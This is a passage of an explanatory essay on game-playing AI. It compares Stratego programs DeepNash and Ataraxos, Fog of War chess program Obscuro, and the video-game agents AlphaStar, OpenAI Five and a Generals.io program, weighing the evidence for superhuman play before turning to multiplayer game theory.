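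DeepStack and Libratus both rely on considering every hand the opponent might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so a program can store a separate number for each. In Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, the list of possible arrangements would be far too long for any computer to store.

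## Large amounts of hidden information in Stratego and Fog of War chess

Stratego is a wargame for two players on a 10-by-10 board. Each player has 40 pieces of 12 types and sets them up in secret on the four nearest rows. The players then take turns moving one piece, and they can see where the enemy pieces are but not their types. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually captures the lower. Capturing the enemy flag wins the game. Stratego has no dice, so the only assumption of chess it drops is perfect information.

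In poker the dealer's shuffle decides what is hidden. Stratego players decide for themselves, so a program must also learn to arrange its pieces well and unpredictably. Each side has eight scouts, six bombs, five miners, four each of three middle ranks, three majors, two colonels and four single pieces. The number of possible arrangements is therefore

40! / (8! · 6! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³

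A Stratego program that tracked every possible arrangement of the opponent's pieces, as DeepStack and Libratus tracked 1,326 poker hands, would need more than 10³³ values at the start of the game. Games also last for hundreds of moves, and each move gives some clue about the piece that made it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier programs had barely reached amateur level.

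### DeepNash

Perolat and colleagues, at DeepMind, gave up on search and tried to learn an equilibrium through self-play alone. Their program, DeepNash, had to overcome the cycling that appeared in the bluffing game, where only the average policies approached the equilibrium. Averaging is awkward with neural networks, because the program must either store every past network or train another one to imitate the average. DeepNash uses a method called regularized Nash dynamics, which makes the current policy itself settle down. It repeats three steps:

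1. Choose a reference policy for each player and change the payoffs so that straying from it is costly. If a player chooses action *a* with probability *π*(*a*), and the reference probability is *π*ᵣ(*a*), the player loses *η* · log[*π*(*a*) / *π*ᵣ(*a*)] and the opponent gains the same amount. The changed game is still zero-sum. The constant *η* sets the strength of the pull.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game. Each action's probability grows at the rate *π*(*a*) · [*Q*(*a*) − *Q̄*], where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff and *Q̄* is the average over all the player's actions. Because of the pull towards the reference, the policies spiral inwards to a single stable point.
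3. Make that stable point the new reference and start again.

The sequence of stable points from step 2 converges to an equilibrium of the original game, although the individual points are not equilibria of that game. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins otherwise. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. If both references start at 99.9% heads and *η* is 0.2, player 1 settles at 90% heads and player 2 at 26%. With those as the new references, they settle at 47% and 39%, then at 48% and 50%, and by the fourth round both are within one percentage point of 50%.

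DeepNash applies the same steps to a large neural network, which takes as input its own pieces, the last 40 moves, and what the rules imply about each enemy piece. For example, a piece that has moved cannot be a bomb. The convergence proof covers the idealised method but not the network, so how close DeepNash comes to equilibrium is an empirical question. The final training run used 768 TPU nodes to update the network and 256 to play games. It took 7.21 million training steps of 768 games each, about 5.5 billion games in total.

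During a match, DeepNash picks its moves at random according to the network's probabilities, with a few corrections. It discards moves with a probability below 3%, because even rare blunders eventually happen in a game of hundreds of moves. It also looks two steps ahead to filter out obvious mistakes, and this filter affected fewer than 1.5% of its turns against people. It does no other search.

The network learned to value information as well as pieces. In one game it had lost two high-ranking pieces, but most of the opponent's strongest pieces had been revealed, while almost all of its own were still hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In another game it chased a colonel with a low-ranking scout as if the scout were the marshal, the highest rank. The opponent attacked the scout with the spy, the one piece that can capture a marshal by attacking it, and lost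 the spy.

### How strong DeepNash was

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games (84%) on Gravon, an online games site. That put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) called the Gravon opponents human experts, as DeepMind had.

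Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, dispute how much the Gravon result shows. Most strong players had left the site by then, and its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. The opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for mistakes typical of programs. They also didn't know that its policy was fixed, which would have let them reuse any trick that worked.

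DeepNash's record at the 2023 Stratego World Championship supports the criticism by Sokota and colleagues, although they had an interest in finding fault because they built a rival program. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. DeepNash was a strong, human-level player, but it had no demonstrated lead over the best human players.

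### Ataraxos: damped self-play

Sokota and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and New York University, built the Stratego program Ataraxos. They released their results in November 2025, and *Nature* published them in 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Ataraxos has one network for arranging its pieces and another for moving them. The two learn together, since the first supplies the second's starting positions and both learn from who wins.

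Like DeepNash, Ataraxos counters cycling during training by pulling its policy towards a reference policy. DeepNash kept the strength of the pull constant and moved the reference, whereas Ataraxos keeps random play as the reference and gradually weakens the pull. It also limits how far the policy may change in one update, and shrinks that limit over time. Early in training, the pull is strong enough to allow large updates without causing cycling. Later the pull must be weak, or it would keep the program playing partly at random, so the updates have to be small.

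Sokota and colleagues found that the program's progress depended heavily on how fast they weakened the pull. The program remained underdeveloped if they weakened it too slowly. When they did so too fast, it improved quickly at first, then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

The researchers also trained the move network only on moves that had turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. The program also learned more from each game as a result, which the researchers had not expected and cannot yet explain.

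### Guessing the hidden pieces and searching

After self-play, the researchers trained a third network, the belief network, to predict the enemy's hidden pieces. They trained it on games between copies of the finished program, using the pieces' true identities from the simulator. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, to produce a complete and plausible arrangement. Ataraxos can then sample likely arrangements without listing all 10³³.

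To choose a move, Ataraxos samples arrangements, tries each candidate move in them, and uses its move network to play on for both sides. After 40 moves it stops, and the network estimates who is winning. The average of these estimates is the candidate's value, *Q*(*a*). In its match against Niemeijer, Ataraxos used 1,000 of these playouts and took about 1.26 seconds a move on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

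A chess program would now play the move with the highest value. Ataraxos instead treats the values as if they had come from one more round of training and makes one more update to its policy, for this decision only. Let *π*(*a*) be the move network's probability for a move and *ρ*(*a*) its probability under random play. With the settings from the Niemeijer match, the new probability is proportional to

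exp{[*Q*(*a*) + 0.02 · log *π*(*a*) + 0.002 · log *ρ*(*a*)] / 0.022}

Suppose two moves are equally likely under both the network and random play, and the search finds that one has a chance of winning one percentage point higher than the other. This is a difference of 0.02 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The better move's probability rises from 50% to 71%, and the other's falls to 29%.

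This formula leaves a 50–50 mix unchanged when the values are equal, so Ataraxos avoids the trap that the caller's search could fall into in the bluffing game.

Sokota and colleagues measured what each part of the search contributed, using Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead corresponds to scoring about 64%:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
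| Search that assumes the enemy has moved at random | 2148 |
| Search without the pull towards the move network | 1733 |

The belief network appears to help, though the margins of error for the second and third rows overlap slightly. In the last row, where the pull was removed, search clearly made the program play far worse than it did with no search, because search chose moves that worked only against the network's own peculiarities. The method imitates a single training step, so extra computing time cannot improve it indefinitely.

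### The match against Niemeijer

Niemeijer played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks in 2025. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had helped develop DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program, according to the researchers' archive of the games, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

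Leaving out the draws, Ataraxos won 15 of 16 decisive games. If the two sides were equally strong and the games independent, the probability of winning at least 15 would be

[16 + 1] / 2¹⁶ = 17 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00026

because 16 of the possible sequences contain exactly one loss and one contains none. That is about 1 chance in 3,900. The same assumptions give a 95% lower bound of about 74% on Ataraxos's true share of decisive games. The games were not really independent, since Niemeijer was studying the program as he went, but that should have helped him.

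At the 2025 World Championship in August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Because these opponents varied in strength, the result is weaker evidence of the gap between Ataraxos and the best players, but it shows that Ataraxos wasn't just well suited to Niemeijer's style.

A version of Ataraxos also won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players in Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side. In the last series, using search, it beat Niemeijer by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws. The techniques also produced record results in the card games Hanabi and *dou dizhu*.

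Ataraxos is superhuman at Stratego by the definition used here. Its worst-case strength is less certain, because one expert looking for weaknesses over 20 games is a far weaker test than the trained adversaries that beat KataGo.

Ataraxos never played DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match and offered to build whatever was needed for it, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Both programs win nearly every game against older programs, so those results don't show which is stronger. The best available comparison is their results against Niemeijer, who beat DeepNash in 2023 and lost heavily to Ataraxos two years later.

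### The training bill and the simulator

Ataraxos was also far cheaper to train:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100s for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

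Sokota and colleagues estimate that the compute for Ataraxos's self-play training cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's. The ratio is approximate because the length of DeepNash's training is based on one of its developers' memory. The costs cover only the final runs, not salaries or the experiments that led to those runs.

Part of the saving came from learning more from each game, and part from the simulator. Sokota and colleagues wrote their own to run entirely on graphics chips, aiming for about 10 million board updates a second. To save memory, it keeps a compact history and rebuilds past positions in the form the networks need only on request. It can also start games from the middle, which search requires, and it uses earlier positions to enforce tournament rules against endless chasing.

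Training used 208 billion moves. At 10 million moves a second, simulating them takes less than six hours, which leaves nearly all of the week for the neural networks. A simulator a thousand times slower would have needed about eight months. Search also depends on the simulator's speed, because 1,000 playouts of 40 moves require at least 40,000 simulated moves for every real one.

Stratego's rules are short and exact, which made a simulator this fast possible. Sokota and colleagues claim more broadly that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

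Both Stratego programs drop the assumption of perfect information during play. They also come closer to dropping it in training than the poker programs did, because the networks that choose moves learn from what each player could see and from the result. However, Ataraxos's belief network must be trained on the true identities of the hidden pieces, which a real opponent would not reveal.

### Fog of War chess

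In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, which may move into an attack its owner cannot see. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays the game.

Much less is hidden in Fog of War chess than in Stratego. In typical games, what a player sees is consistent with about 17,000 positions on average, and a computer can list them all. The difficulty is in what each player knows about the other's knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. Search methods for poker generally have to consider every situation that is possible given the common knowledge. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million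 of these, one for each way of dealing two cards to each player, while Fog of War chess can have more than 10¹⁸.

The number is so large because each player is also unsure which positions the other considers possible. White may not know which of several positions is real. In some of them, Black would consider positions that White has already ruled out, and in some of those, White would consider still more. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two positions that look unrelated but are linked by nine such steps, even though each side has made only two moves.

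Obscuro cuts the chain short. On each turn it does the following:

1. It updates its list of all the positions consistent with what it has seen, and draws a few hundred at random if its earlier calculations don't already cover enough.
2. It builds a tree of possible continuations from these positions and from its calculations on the previous turn. The tree keeps positions that Obscuro has ruled out but the opponent might still believe in, because bluffing depends on them. It drops a position once Obscuro knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out.
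3. It computes an approximate equilibrium for this tree, using a descendant of counterfactual regret minimization.
4. It extends the tree along lines that the current policies make likely, plus some less explored ones, and recomputes the equilibrium until time runs out. The chess engine Stockfish evaluates new positions as though nothing were hidden.
5. It picks a move at random from at most three candidates, or plays the likeliest one if it cannot be confident that mixing is safe.

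The shortcut in step 2 can miss the right move, since that move sometimes depends on a dropped position, but it works well in practice. Obscuro scored 85% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program, also by Zhang and Sandholm. The evaluation matters too. A version that replaced Stockfish with a simple count of material and visible squares scored only 18% against the full Obscuro, though it still beat the earlier program.

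Good play in Fog of War chess needs mixed strategies, even though the game has no element of chance. If a player's moves were predictable, the opponent could work out where the pieces were and would in effect be playing ordinary chess. Obscuro therefore deliberately takes risks. As Black, it will very occasionally lose in two moves, because always guarding against an early queen attack would hurt its results more than the rare loss does.

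Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. In August 2024 it played 20 games against the top-ranked Fog of War chess player on chess.com, the main site for the game, and won 16–4. If the two were equally strong, Obscuro would win by at least that margin 0.6% of the time. Zhang and Sandholm's figure of 1.2% also counts losses by at least that margin. Obscuro ran on a six-core desktop computer and needed no self-play training of its own, although it benefited from the long development of Stockfish.

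Obscuro's match meets the standard for superhuman play, but by a smaller margin than Ataraxos's. The 95% lower bound on Obscuro's share of wins is about 60%, compared with 74% for Ataraxos. Each side had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, which favours a computer. People rarely play Fog of War chess more slowly than that, so nobody knows how a leading human would do with hours to think.

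Zhang and Sandholm presented Obscuro at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 and called Fog of War chess the turn-based zero-sum game with the most hidden information in which a program was superhuman. That claim was already out of date, because Ataraxos had reached superhuman play in Stratego, which has more hidden information. Obscuro's method could not play Stratego unchanged, because it stores every possible position and uses an engine for a closely related game to evaluate positions. Ataraxos uses trained networks for both tasks. Sokota and colleagues suggest that Obscuro's way of limiting what the players know about each other's knowledge might give Ataraxos a search that keeps improving with more time.

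## Real-time and simultaneous play in video games

Stratego and Fog of War chess hide a great deal, but they keep the turns of ordinary chess. One player moves while the other waits, and the board stays as it is while either of them thinks. Strategy video games drop both of these assumptions. People usually call such games "real-time", which runs together three properties that a game can have separately:

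- Moves are simultaneous if each player must choose before seeing the other's choice.
- Play is in real time if the game carries on while a player thinks.
- Time is continuous if the game has no smallest step, so that something can happen at any instant.

A game can have simultaneous moves without real-time play, as rock-paper-scissors does. The video games discussed here, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io, have both. None of them poses the problem of continuous time, which robots face.

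### Choosing at the same moment

Simultaneous moves are a form of hidden information that lasts for one turn. The game is the same if player 1 writes down a move, player 2 moves without seeing it, and both then see the result.

Suppose one player can attack either of two bases, and the other can defend only one. The attacker has a 30% chance of winning the game if the attacked base is defended, 90% if it is the undefended main base, and 60% if it is the undefended smaller base. If the defender sees which base will be attacked, they can defend it and hold the attacker's chance to 30%. If the attacker sees the defence first, the defender's best choice is to protect the main base, and the attacker's chance is 60%.

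When the attacker and defender must choose at the same time, each needs a mixed strategy. The attacker should attack the main base one-third of the time, and the defender should guard it two-thirds of the time. The attacker then wins 50% of games, whichever base the defender guards.

The equation for perfect play becomes

*V*(*s*) = max over *p* of min over *b* of Σ *p*(*a*) · *V*(*T*(*s*, *a*, *b*))

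where *p* is a mixed strategy for player 1, *a* is a move drawn from it, and *b* is player 2's move. If nothing else is hidden, a computer could still work backwards from the end of the game, because both moves become public before the next choice. At each position it would have to solve a small table of payoffs like the one for the two bases, instead of taking a single maximum or minimum.

### Thousands of short turns

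In chess, thinking only uses up a player's clock time, but in a real-time game the opponent can keep moving while the player thinks, so the chosen move may no longer fit the position. Ataraxos's search, for example, took about 1.26 seconds a move, and Generals.io would have advanced two turns in that time.

Inside the computer, however, these games still run in turns. The software updates the game in fixed steps, and a program chooses an action at every step or every few steps:

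| Game | Length of a step | How often the program acts | Decisions in a typical game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io | 500 milliseconds | Every step | About 730 |
| StarCraft II | 45 milliseconds | About every 370 milliseconds | Thousands |
| Dota 2 | 33 milliseconds | About every 133 milliseconds | About 20,000 |

Chess games usually last about 80 moves and Go games about 150, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the paper on OpenAI's Dota 2 program.

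With so many small decisions, it is hard for a learning program to tell which of them won the game. Programs often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a number *γ*, slightly below 1, for each step that passes before it arrives. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead a program looks by

*H* = *t* / (1 − *γ*)

where *t* is the time between decisions. If *H* is three minutes, a reward three minutes away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. When the researchers took a skilled version of their program and continued its training with *H* set between 6 and 12 minutes, it improved more than it did at three minutes.

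The three programs described below play without searching. Each uses a neural network that takes in what the player can currently see and some memory of the game so far, and returns an action in a fraction of a second.

### How AlphaStar learned from people

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game whose main competitive form has two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources and builds an army, and loses if all their buildings are destroyed. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. They choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies.

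DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a player can combine an action, a group of units and a target in about 10²⁶ ways. A program that started from random play, as AlphaZero did, would have almost no chance of finding a good strategy. Building an air force, for example, takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. A program that already fights well on the ground will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, so it learns to avoid them.

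The researchers therefore first trained a network to imitate human players by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. After this imitation training, the network was already better than 84% of ranked players.

Human games also guided the next stage of training, in which the program learned by playing against copies and variants of itself. It was penalized for departing from the choices of the network trained to imitate humans. In some games it was also rewarded for following the build order (the first 20 buildings and units) of a randomly chosen human game. In a simplified test on one map, a version trained with all this help had an Elo rating of 1,540. A version trained without human games was rated 149, below StarCraft II's built-in "Very Easy" opponent at 418.

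### The league

Plain self-play was also prone to the cycling seen in the bluffing game. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even practice against a mixture of all past versions did not produce strong programs, so the researchers trained a league of twelve:

- three main agents, one for each race, which learned to beat every opponent in the league;
- three main exploiters, which learned to beat the current main agents and so exposed their weaknesses;
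- six league exploiters, which looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve as extra opponents and had produced almost 900 players by the end. From time to time it also reset the exploiters to the imitating network, so they could start afresh in looking for tricks.

Main agents played half their games against past players, favoring the ones they found hardest to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability *x*, the opponent's weight in the draw is (1 − *x*)ᵏ. With *k* = 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent that it always beats never comes up. Most of the remaining games were ordinary self-play.

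In the simplified tests, a program trained by self-play alone had almost the same rating as one trained on a mixture of self-play and games against weighted past opponents. But its win rate against the earlier version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the program trained on the mixture. Adding the exploiters then raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

AlphaStar dropped the assumption of perfect information during play but not during training, when the part of the network that estimates who is winning received the opponent's view as well as its own. In one test, removing the opponent's view from training reduced the program's win rate from 82% to 22%.

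Each of the twelve programs trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, for a total of 384 TPUs and about 17,000 TPU-days. Running 192,000 games at once also took roughly 50,000 CPU cores. In a match, AlphaStar needed only one consumer graphics card.

### The dispute over speed

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat the StarCraft II professionals Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch 5–0 each, though Wünsch was not playing his usual race. The main objection was that a computer could win just by giving commands faster and more accurately than any person. That version did not have to move a camera around the map, as people do. Critics also pointed to its perfectly precise clicks and its freedom to save up its permitted actions for a burst at a decisive moment. A prototype that had to use a camera then lost to Komincz in a further game.

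The final version of AlphaStar played under tighter limits. It had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. In live games, its actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after it received an image of the game. It also set the time of its next look at the game in advance, on average 370 milliseconds ahead, so it could be slow to detect unexpected events. Its designers did not impose the 110-millisecond delay in training, so the assumption that the game waits for the player was dropped only in live games.

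On the official server, AlphaStar averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, while human players averaged 234 to 317. Its peak rates were also lower. Wünsch, who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, considered the conditions fair.

These counts don't settle the dispute because, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, human and program actions are hard to compare. Many human clicks are redundant, while a program can make every action different and exact. The cap would also allow all 22 actions within a single second. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, and it received some information that people have to remember or work out. Yet speed alone probably doesn't explain its results. When the researchers raised the action limit in their tests, the program played worse, possibly because it refined its fighting technique instead of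 learning more strategies.

### AlphaStar's rating

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The final version played 30 games with each race and earned ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

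AlphaStar was not shown to beat the best players. If 0.2% of 90,000 players were above it, that is about 180 people. Wünsch was rated 6,336, higher than AlphaStar with any race. Under the formula the researchers used, a player with rating *r* beats one with rating *r*′ with probability

Φ[(*r* − *r*′) / 568]

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Wünsch would therefore be expected to win 54% of games against AlphaStar's Protoss and 81% against its Zerg. David Churchill, a computer scientist who ran StarCraft tournaments for programs, said at the time that AlphaStar was not close to world-champion level.

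The researchers kept AlphaStar anonymous so that opponents would play normally, but this also protected the program, because nobody could study it over many games and repeat whatever worked. AlphaStar was a strong human-level player, but Vinyals and colleagues say the test did not directly measure how exploitable it was. Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a building in the other team's base. Teammates share what they can see, so a program that controls all five heroes is in effect a single player. OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network, each choosing among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions for its own hero.

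OpenAI Five played a slightly different game from the one professionals play. It supported only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Simple scripts decided which items to buy and which abilities to acquire. The network also received everything its team could see at every step, whereas people have to click around the map to see the same information. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical human reaction to something visible.

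OpenAI Five learned without human games. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, and it received extra rewards for progress such as collecting resources. Unlike AlphaStar, it did not use its opponent's view of the game in training, so it dropped the assumption of perfect information in both training and play.

The simulator was the Dota 2 software, and a training game could take up to two hours. At first the researchers waited for each game to end before training the network on it. By then the network had changed thousands of times, so the old data was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines running the games sent in their data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

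Training ran for a total of 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. At its peak, it used 1,536 graphics chips just to update the network.

### Keeping up with a changing game

Valve, the company behind Dota 2, regularly changes the game's heroes, items and map. OpenAI was also adding features during training. Restarting training after each change would have been too expensive, so the researchers developed a technique they called surgery. They built a network that fitted the new version of the game but made the same choices as the old network, then continued training. One way to keep the choices the same is to set all the connections from a new input to zero, so that the input has no effect until training changes them.

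The researchers performed more than twenty such operations. The last game update they adopted came eight days before their match against the world champions.

Surgery saved time but produced a weaker player than training from scratch. After the matches, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. The training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and the new network won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. However, restarting after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months at that pace, and much of the new run's efficiency came from the old one.

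### The champions and the public

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first program to beat the reigning world champions of a professional video game when it defeated OG 2–0. Two games are weak evidence that it was the better team, since an equally good team would win both a quarter of the time.

Five days later, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, and without those the win rate is 99.0%. Most of the opponents were much weaker than OG, so the results are evidence that the program was reliable, not that it was better than the best professionals.

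The 42 losses came against 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once. That may mean some players had found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

OpenAI Five was at least human-level with 17 heroes, but nobody tested it with all 117. Berner and colleagues call it superhuman, which may be true in the restricted game, but two games against the best team are too few to show it.

### Generals.io

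The best evidence of superhuman play in a real-time strategy game comes from a much simpler game, Generals.io, which is played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Each player has a general and an army that grows as the player takes more territory, and the first to capture the other's general wins. Every half second, both players may move troops from one square to an adjacent one, and the moves take effect simultaneously. Players see only the squares they own and those next to them, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total army and territory.

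The rules therefore limit both sides to one move per half second, which removes most of the dispute over clicking speed. The pace still favours a computer. The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) typically chose a move in 32 milliseconds on a laptop.

An earlier program by Straka and Schmid had reached the game's top 25 with methods like those behind AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. It imitated expert games, received extra rewards for progress during a game, and trained as a group of three networks. The new program instead started from random play, learned only from wins and losses, and always played against its current self.

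Plain self-play still needed help to get started. Two random players on a full-sized map almost never capture a general, so they have nothing to learn from. Training therefore began with the generals 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them further apart in stages, up to the normal distance of at least 17.

They also borrowed two techniques from Ataraxos. First, they trained only on the quarter of moves that had turned out much better or worse than expected, which doubled the number of training rounds the program could complete in a day. Second, they played matches with an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds. Once training was well under way, this average beat the latest network by about 65 Elo points. It may be stronger because it keeps some skill against styles of play that the latest network no longer plays against.

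Extra rewards sped up early learning. In a smaller experiment, programs that received them led those that didn't by 150 Elo points after one day and about 90 after two. Straka and colleagues suspect that the lead would shrink further with more training, so the simpler method partly replaces human design with computing.

The final run used only four Nvidia H200 chips for seven days, which was possible because the simulator can play 42.8 million turns a second on one chip. The simulator also reproduced 10,000 recorded games exactly. Training therefore still assumed an exact simulator and a game that waits for the player. It dropped the assumption of perfect information, because the network learned only from what its own side could see.

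It seems to have learned to guess the enemy general's location without a separate belief network like Ataraxos's. The researchers divided the board into 64 blocks and checked which block one part of the network weighted most. After the two sides had met, but before the general was visible, that block contained the general on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

### How strong the Generals.io program is

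The program played on the game's public ladder from April to June 2026 and finished first in all ten weekly rankings that overlapped that period. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games.

By September, the program had winning records against the two highest-rated human players. It had beaten Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. If the program and its opponent were equally strong, the chance of a result that lopsided would be less than 1 in 10¹⁴ against Mithraaaa and about 3% against shimatetsu. The 95% lower bounds on the program's true win rates are 68% and 51%, respectively.

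The program is superhuman at two-player Generals.io by the definition used here. The network did not change during these games, so Mithraaaa had 256 chances to find a weakness in it, far more than Niemeijer had against Ataraxos. But Generals.io has only several thousand active players and no professional circuit like StarCraft II's, so its best players have probably explored it less thoroughly.

### StarCraft II, Dota 2 and League of Legends since 2019

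No program appears to have surpassed AlphaStar or OpenAI Five in their own games. As of early December 2026, no program is known to have beaten the top professionals in a fair series at StarCraft II, or at Dota 2 with the full set of heroes. This may be partly because the developers moved on. David Silver, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, said in 2019 that DeepMind might not try to improve it much further.

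The most prominent new attempt concerns League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk announced that he wanted Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, to play the best human team in 2026. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Musk said the model would see the game only through a camera, with its reaction time and click rate limited to an average person's. These limits would avoid most of the objections to AlphaStar's early matches. The model would also have to learn the game by reading about it and experimenting, which would be a much larger change from earlier methods than the choice of game.

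T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third world championship in a row, accepted the challenge, and a co-founder of the game's developer, Riot Games, offered to discuss it (Sheep Esports, 2025). Grok 5 was expected in the first quarter of 2026 (Financial News, 2025, *Faker, Let's Compete*), but no match had been reported by early December 2026. By then T1 had lost its title after a 3–1 defeat to the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming in the semi-final of the 2026 world championship (유, 2026, *T1은 BLG에 졌지만 '페이커'는 작년의 자신에게 지지 않았다*), so a match against the current champions would no longer be against T1.

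## More than two players, and partners as well as rivals

Every game described so far has two sides, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. Dice, hidden cards and simultaneous moves made good play harder to find, but a Nash equilibrium was still a sensible target. In a game with a third player or a partner, a program can play its part of an equilibrium perfectly and still do badly.

### What two players guarantee

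Let *u*(*p*, *q*) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses policy *p* and player 2 uses policy *q*, and suppose the policies *P* and *Q* form a Nash equilibrium. By definition, player 2 cannot gain by switching from *Q* to any other policy *q*. In a zero-sum game, player 1 loses only what player 2 gains, so for every *q*

*u*(*P*, *q*) ≥ *u*(*P*, *Q*)

In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, the right-hand side is zero, so Player 1 cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The same holds in an unbalanced game if the players alternate sides.

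The two players can compute different equilibria separately, and each policy will still secure its own side's share, so the two policies together are also an equilibrium. A program can therefore train against itself and then play an unfamiliar opponent. Given enough computing, self-play with a method such as counterfactual regret minimization will find a suitable policy.

The guarantee is only against losing. Choosing rock, paper or scissors at random breaks even against everyone, including someone who always plays rock. Programs win at larger games because their opponents make mistakes that hurt their own results. The guarantee also requires an exact equilibrium, and the ring attack on KataGo showed that a strong program can be far from one.

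### A third player

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show what goes wrong with three players. The players simultaneously pick points on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the nearest rival. The only equilibria are those with the players evenly spaced.

*Let's Read*, an online guide to that paper, describes an island with twelve places for a stand, like the numbers on a clock. Stands at twelve, four and eight o'clock are evenly spaced, and so are three other arrangements. Suppose each player picks one of the four arrangements at random, then one of its three places. Wherever the first player lands, the second must land on one of two places out of twelve, and the third on the only one left. The chance that they end up evenly spaced is

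2/12 × 1/12 = 1/72

Each of the three players has followed an equilibrium, but 71 times in 72 their combined choices do not form an equilibrium. A player who always chooses twelve o'clock is not protected either, because the others may set up at eleven and one.

Equilibria are also harder to compute outside two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2019 that the best complete method for games with more than two players could handle only a handful of strategies per player. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard as two-player games that aren't zero-sum, because any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and absorbs any surplus or shortfall.

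### Partners and conventions

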